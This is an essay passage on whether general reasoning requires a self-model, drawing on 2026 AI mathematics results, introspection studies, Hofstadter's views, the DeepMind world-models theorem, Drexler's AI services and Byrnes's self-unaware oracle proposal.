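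In August, Anthropic described a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros carry information about the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, says all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them. An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent while trying to prove the whole hypothesis. A staff member who is not a mathematician gave Claude the task and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. On a second try, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

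In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three literals per clause, grows exponentially with the number of variables n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic's paper, gives an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments and whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. The proof has a formal version in Lean.

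The discovery does not make SAT solvers faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. The model was superhuman at reasoning about 3-SAT in general, but the solvers that win the SAT Competition remain far better at solving individual formulas.

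The systems in this section range from narrow to general:

| System | Starting point | Form of its proofs | What checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire and E | Hand-written rules | Formal logic | Each step follows a fixed rule |
| AlphaProof | Network trained on code and mathematics | Lean | Lean |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | General model, specialised for Lean | Lean | Lean |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Language models specialised for proofs | Ordinary language, then Lean | Lean |
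| DeepSeekMath-V2 | General model, specialised for proofs | Ordinary language | The model itself |
| Claude, 2026 results | Research versions of a general model | Ordinary language, then Lean | Copies of Claude, mathematicians and Lean |

The research versions of Claude may have had extra mathematical training, but they belong to a family of models that also write software and answer everyday questions.

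### What language models know about themselves

Developers train these general models on large amounts of text, including text about AI, and usually train them further to answer questions about their name, maker and abilities. The models therefore contain a lot of information about themselves, unlike Vampire or AlphaProof's proof network.

Some of this information does not come from descriptions in the training text. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained language models to prefer risky options in economic choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, though the training examples never described this tendency. Jack Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activation pattern for a concept to a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In the best setting,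 Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Both studies suggest that models have some access to facts about themselves, although in Lindsey's it was unreliable. Neither tested whether this access helps with mathematics.

Anthropic's account of the zeta result gives slight evidence that a model's beliefs about its own abilities can hinder its mathematical work. Claude at first doubted that it could make progress. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. The staff member mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped. Text about AI describes older, weaker models, so a model that learns its limits from such text will tend to underestimate itself. AlphaProof's matchmaker avoids this problem because it uses only recent results.

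Claude's successful try also used far more computation and many more copies than the first, so it might have succeeded without encouragement. If the doubt mattered, it probably affected Claude's reasoning about how long to keep trying, not the validity of its proofs.

This weakens one form of the counterexample argument. In 2021, Alexander could cite the strongest chess and Go programs as solvers with no self-awareness in any ordinary sense. Nobody can say the same of the strongest mathematical solvers in 2026 without further evidence, because they can describe what they are. But this doesn't show that they need that ability to solve problems. The same models can also translate French and suggest recipes, and nobody concludes that refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis requires either skill.

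AlphaProof shows that a system can reach silver-medal level at the IMO with a network that only writes Lean tactics and estimates the length of proofs. But it is much smaller and older than the models that settled open problems, so we can learn little about self-knowledge from the gap between them.

### An experiment that removes self-knowledge

None of the mathematical results above comes from an experiment that removed a model's knowledge of itself and measured the effect on its proofs. Such an experiment could start with DeepSeekMath-V2, whose self-assessment is easy to isolate. Researchers would train three versions with the same amount of computation:

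1. One assesses its own proofs, as the original does.
2. One assesses proofs by a different model of similar strength.
3. One gets no reward for assessing proofs.

If the first two did equally well and both beat the third, learning to check proofs would help, whoever wrote them. If the first beat the second, information about the model's own typical mistakes would probably help too.

Testing the effect of a self-concept would be harder. Researchers could train two general models from scratch, one without any text about AI and the other without an equal amount of other technical text. They would then give both models the same mathematical training, without teaching either a name or a role. They would have to confirm that the model trained without AI text knew less about itself, since it might work out some facts from practice. They could then give both models the same unproved statements and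 computing budget.

An easier test would give false information to two versions of an existing model. One would be given the wrong maker and design, and the other a success rate on hard problems much lower than its real one. If only the second version got worse at mathematics, and did so because it gave up sooner, the model's mathematical performance would depend on an accurate estimate of its own ability but not on accurate information about what it is.

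## Whether narrow superhuman performance can refute a claim about general reasoning

Without such experiments, the case against the necessity claim still relies mostly on narrow programs. How much these programs can prove depends on the content of the claim.

A single exception refutes a claim that every A needs B, but the exception has to be an A. Whales have no gills, but they don't refute the claim that every fish needs gills, because whales aren't fish. A chess endgame table plays better than any person and holds no information about the program that reads it, so it refutes the claim that every superhuman performance needs a self-model. It can't refute the claim that general reasoning needs one, because looking up chess positions is not general reasoning.

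| Claim | What a counterexample would have to be | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Every superhuman performance needs a self-model | A superhuman program without one | Chess endgame tables, which qualify |
| Every general reasoner needs a self-model | A general reasoner without one | General language models, but they can describe themselves |
| Every general reasoner that acts in a world containing it needs a self-model | A general agent without one | Language models working as agents, but they can describe themselves too |

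The last two rows don't support the claim much either, since language models may not need the information they hold about themselves.

A narrow program can also refute an argument for a claim without refuting the claim. Suppose someone argues that general reasoning requires a self-concept because it requires planning, and planning requires a self-concept. AlphaZero plans many moves ahead without a self-concept, so the argument fails, but general reasoning could still require one for some other reason. Other narrow programs support a similar premise. A poker program that searches for its next bet needs a model of its own policy, and a general reasoner that played poker by the same method would need one too.

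### How much a chess program should change anyone's mind

Evidence can make a claim less likely without refuting it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that general reasoning needs a self-model could use the rule to work out how far to revise that estimate after learning that a superhuman chess program has none.

If the claim is true, this news is still what one would expect, because nothing in the rules of chess concerns the player. Say its probability is 0.9. If the claim is false, the news is slightly more likely, say 0.95. The new probability of the claim is:

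(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

The chess program lowers this person's probability by about one percentage point. Five independent cases of the same strength would lower it to 0.43, and it would take 41 to bring it below 0.1. Chess, Go and shogi are not independent cases, because AlphaZero plays all three by the same method.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends mainly on their ratio. Suppose someone believed that chess itself needs a self-model, and that belief gave the same program a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.9. Their confidence in the belief would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. A program is therefore strong evidence against a theory that ruled it out but hardly any evidence against one that allowed for it, which is why it matters what people predicted before the programs existed.

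### Hofstadter's prediction

In a well-known prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but only if they were generally intelligent, and that they would then be as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, one might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system", or step back from a task and look at it from outside. A program that did this would have to represent its own activity, so Hofstadter came close to predicting that superhuman chess needs a self-model.

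Deep Blue, which the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes as a specialised chess computer, beat Kasparov in 1997. It could not discuss poetry or even chess. Ernest Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not have said whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote after Kasparov had won an earlier match against Deep Blue, and thought that match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, working out where Deep Blue was weak and steering towards those positions. Davis expected later programs to withstand this strategy, but held that a reasoner able to step outside the game would always be far more adaptable than one that could not.

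The attacks on KataGo complicate that argument, because the program that found KataGo's weakness had no higher-level view of Go or of itself.

In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won the opening game of the earlier match, The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter as saying "I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realised that it didn't, and that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, as one can fly without flapping one's wings. He no longer linked chess to general intelligence, but he still linked general intelligence to the ability to step back.

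Hofstadter could legitimately keep his belief about what general intelligence requires, since Deep Blue was no counterexample to it. But he based that belief on the same intuition that had been wrong about what chess requires, the one case anyone could check. Narrow programs are weak evidence against the claim about general reasoning, but they are stronger evidence against trusting people's sense of what a task requires. A defender who answers every new success by calling the task narrow also has to say in advance which task would count as general.

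Language models changed Hofstadter's view further. In 2023 he told Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that it was misleading to call the output of systems like ChatGPT meaningless. He thought symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world, and that these systems' symbols increasingly did. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the systems were. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes him as surprised that "deep thinking" could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

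That surprise bears more directly on the present question than chess does. Hofstadter's theory is that the self arises from a "strange loop", in which a system's symbols come to refer back to the system. A one-directional network seemed like the wrong kind of machine to produce such a loop. However, a language model takes its own earlier words as input as it writes, so the running system contains a loop even if one pass through the network does not. Hofstadter has not abandoned the theory. In an interview with Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he said that it explains "quite clearly" what "I" and consciousness are, and that he was very frightened of AI.

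### A theorem about what general agents must know

Intuition is not the only way to find out what a general agent requires. Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
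- Each action leads from each state to the next with fixed probabilities.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to n sub-goals in order, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
- For every one of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

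Here, a world model is a list of the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. According to the theorem, anyone can recover an approximate version of that list from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70 percent of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure offers the robot a choice of two goals for ten pushes. Either the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot has to commit to one goal with its first action, and the researcher repeats the offer with different values of r.

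| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A robot that always chooses well switches at r = 7, so the researcher can infer that the door opens between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

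Real agents make mistakes, which blurs the switching point. If P is the true probability, the estimate is off by at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.07. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.007. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, gives the probability to within about 0.02 with 10,001 sub-goals. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to meet this standard on long goals, even if it usually fails. Rare events are an exception. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the error bound at 101 sub-goals and δ = 0.1 is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

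Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

The result provably does not hold for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. It picks the same door whether the doors open 60 and 50 percent of the time or 99 and 1 percent. Even perfect short-horizon play therefore sets no useful limit on what those probabilities could be.

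The theorem doesn't apply to chess programs. They pursue one goal instead of many, and a captured piece never returns to the board, so most positions can't be reached again. Because the theorem is about generality, it is more relevant than another example of superhuman play.

### Random agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes three of the assumptions. It allows agents to choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always achieve at least half the best possible success, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

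The set of goals can also be much smaller. The agent only needs to choose between two sequences, such as "the door opens r times in a row" and "the door fails to open once". With the 70 percent door, the probability is 0.34 for three openings in a row, 0.24 for four, and 0.3 for one failure. A good agent therefore prefers three openings to the failure, but the failure to four openings. Those two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

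The third extension is to agents that can't fully see which state they are in. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive, since it holds even if all states look the same. It holds because the goals in the proof set no deadline. After the first choice, the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right place, so its only real decision is which option is more likely to come true. Penalising slowness might make the result false. The result also fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, because an agent to which every state looks alike could then be perfect without knowing anything about the world.

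### Does containing a model mean using one?

A world model in this sense is weaker than the term suggests, because the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it when planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that any policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that the model may need high accuracy only for the transitions that decide whether the agent succeeds.

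An older result had a worse version of this problem. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that does the same thing in every state. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version, in which an outside observer can interpret the regulator as updating beliefs. The model may still be trivial, and it depends partly on how the observer describes the system.

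Their version of the theorem also covers a system that regulates its own internal state, as an animal regulates its temperature. Even in that case, the model the theorem yields is of the environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that a system that controls itself also models itself.

### Could the theorem cover the agent too?

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* covers whatever is in the environment an agent's goals concern, so it applies to the solver only if the solver is part of that environment. Some of the solver could be. If a robot's battery level is part of the state, and its goals include making a certain number of trips on one charge, its policy must contain the probability that a trip drains the battery. That probability is a self-model in the broad sense, but it doesn't identify whose battery it is, and another robot with the same battery could use the same figure.

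Extending this to the whole solver conflicts with the assumptions. A switched-off robot can't return to its earlier state by its own actions, so some mistakes are final. As a robot learns, the probabilities that involve its own future behaviour change. An agent also can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it, since the model would have to include itself. Meulemans and colleagues try to handle such cases with their theory of embedded agents, but they start from an agent that predicts its own actions and don't prove that every capable agent must do so.

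A narrower extension looks more promising. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can repair a machine or fetch an engineer. Suppose the engineer's success rate varies from day to day and the robot is told what it is. If the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time, it should attempt the repair when the engineer's rate is lower and fetch the engineer when it is higher. A robot that chooses well at every rate will switch near 80 percent, so its policy must contain an estimate of its own success rate. A clumsier robot would need to switch at a lower rate, so the estimate depends on the solver as well as the machine being repaired.

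Neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes proves a result of this kind. Such a proof would support the claim that general agents need a self-model, at least for agents that have to choose between their own work and other people's. But the self-model would be an estimate of accuracy, not a self-concept. The robot could store it as a fact about how hard the machines are to repair, much as AlphaZero's value function mixes the quality of a position with the quality of AlphaZero's own play. The result would not apply to a system that never faces such a choice.

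### Building general ability from narrow services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that general capability could come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. Some services would design and improve others, so the collection could keep extending its range without any single agent pursuing its own goals. If every service lacked a self-model and the collection could do anything a general reasoner can, it might be the missing counterexample.

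Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred specialised SAT solvers into one general-purpose solver, which shows the approach working on a small scale, though only within SAT. A broader collection needs to send each task to a service that can do it, and this requires information about which services exist and how reliable they are. Since the solver is the whole running system, this information is about the solver, even if no individual service has information about itself.

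A defender of Drexler can reply that a directory of services is a very modest self-model. It could be a table of error rates that doesn't represent the collection of services as one thing in the world. Drexler's proposal is therefore a stronger possible counterexample to the claim that general reasoning needs a self-concept than to the claim that it needs any self-model.

Steven Byrnes doubted that such a collection could compete. In the discussion of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he predicted in 2019 that networks trained to predict internet data would reach general intelligence, "leaving little narrow AI services in the dust". The general models of 2026 support much of his prediction, although they also use search engines, proof checkers and other specialised programs.

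### Is generality the wrong target?

Another response is to stop asking about general reasoning. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are not general reasoners either. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with computers. People seem general to themselves because they can't see the tasks they can't do.

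The group, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, also argues that with limited computation, a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one that spreads its computation over many. They think, for example, that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry. Instead of general intelligence, they propose a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people can't. They would measure progress by how fast it learns.

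Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

Both points can be true, and neither settles whether specialised systems outperform general ones. The group relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. But people only need systems that are good at the problems that matter to someone, and these have a lot in common. In 2026, general language models did best on the theory of 3-SAT, while specialised solvers did best on actual formulas.

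If the argument succeeds, nothing reasons generally, so the claim that general reasoning needs a self-model applies to nothing. But we can still ask whether a system that can quickly learn almost any useful task needs a self-model. Goldfeder and colleagues think world models would help such a system, but don't discuss self-models. A fast learner does have to select what to practise, and AlphaProof's matchmaker does this using a record of AlphaProof's own successes and failures. It is unknown whether a learner could be as fast without such a record.

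### The self-unaware oracle

Byrnes's oracle would be a counterexample of the right kind, if someone built it. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to predict missing pieces of a huge body of data, such as the whole internet. In the process it builds a model of the world in which nothing marks the system itself as special. People would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, then read the scenario and try the treatment themselves.

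The oracle could know facts about itself without recognising that they were about itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project used that computer, but it would not conclude that the project was "me". Once its cure became famous, it would try to predict the famous oracle's behaviour as it would anything else's. If it were then asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might describe scientists getting the answer from that oracle. To avoid this, Byrnes suggested asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle.

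Even a working oracle would not refute every version of the claim. Information about itself that shaped its predictions would be a self-model in the broad sense, so the oracle would lack only a self-concept.

The main objection came from a commenter who agreed that such an oracle might be safe but said "we have no idea how to do this". A system that knows it affects the world can often predict the world better, so training for better predictions may produce that knowledge even if nobody wants it. Byrnes had given three examples of systems that might stay unaware of themselves. The commenter noted that one of them, an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex, sounded like a description of people, who are self-aware.

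Byrnes accepted part of this. He withdrew his argument that a deterministic computation is automatically self-unaware. He also withdrew his claim about an idealised computer that searches for the best possible predictor, because the predictor it found might be self-aware even if the search was not. He still thought engineers could keep a program's records of its own operation separate from its model of the world, and described this as a security design problem.

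Keeping the information out of the training data looks harder. Another commenter had worked for a company that removed personal details from its customer data to meet European legal standards. The company later found it could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people.

A commenter also questioned whether the system's ignorance of itself would make it harmless, since evolution has no self-knowledge yet preserves whatever happens to survive. Byrnes replied that repeating an action that has worked differs from choosing one for its expected effects in the world, and that a self-unaware system could not do the second. But a predictor can settle on answers that shape the world without foreseeing that they will, as in the example of forecasts that change traffic.

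Byrnes conceded from the start, in a footnote, that a self-unaware agent would immediately begin to model itself and adjust its behaviour to that model, unless there was a trick he had not thought of. He therefore proposed a counterexample only to the claim about general reasoners, and more or less accepted the claim about general agents.

### The case against a single scale of intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the view that intelligence is a single scale, with general reasoners ranked above chess programs. The argument from chess to general reasoning often relies on this view. It assumes that whatever chess programs do without, general reasoners may do without too.

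On one definition, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so two equally plausible scoring systems might rate the same program very differently. People fail at most goals in the deep sea or in interstellar space, but they don't deserve a low score for that, and neither does a language model for failing in a desert without electricity. Generality is therefore a matter of degree along many dimensions, with no sharp break between narrow and general.

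Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. KataGo, which can fail to recognize rings of stones, fits this description well. They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't show broad ability.

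Chess programs can't show that a general reasoner could do without a self-model, because skill at chess is not a lesser degree of general reasoning. People's reasoning comes with self-knowledge, but that is also poor evidence that a machine's must. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list self-monitoring for errors among the features that may vary between minds with different designs. A system could be far better than people at mathematics while knowing much less than they do about what it is.

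One reply is that comparisons can be meaningful without an exact scale. A system that does better than another at every task is more capable however one weights the tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The distinction between narrow and general can be useful without a precise boundary, like the distinction between a village and a city.

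The world-model theorem suggests a better reply, which needs neither a scale nor a boundary. For a given set of goals and a failure rate, the theorem proves what any agent that meets that standard must represent. Someone who thinks general reasoning needs a self-model could likewise specify the tasks and the level of success that require one. Choosing between one's own repair and an engineer's would be a reasonable first task.
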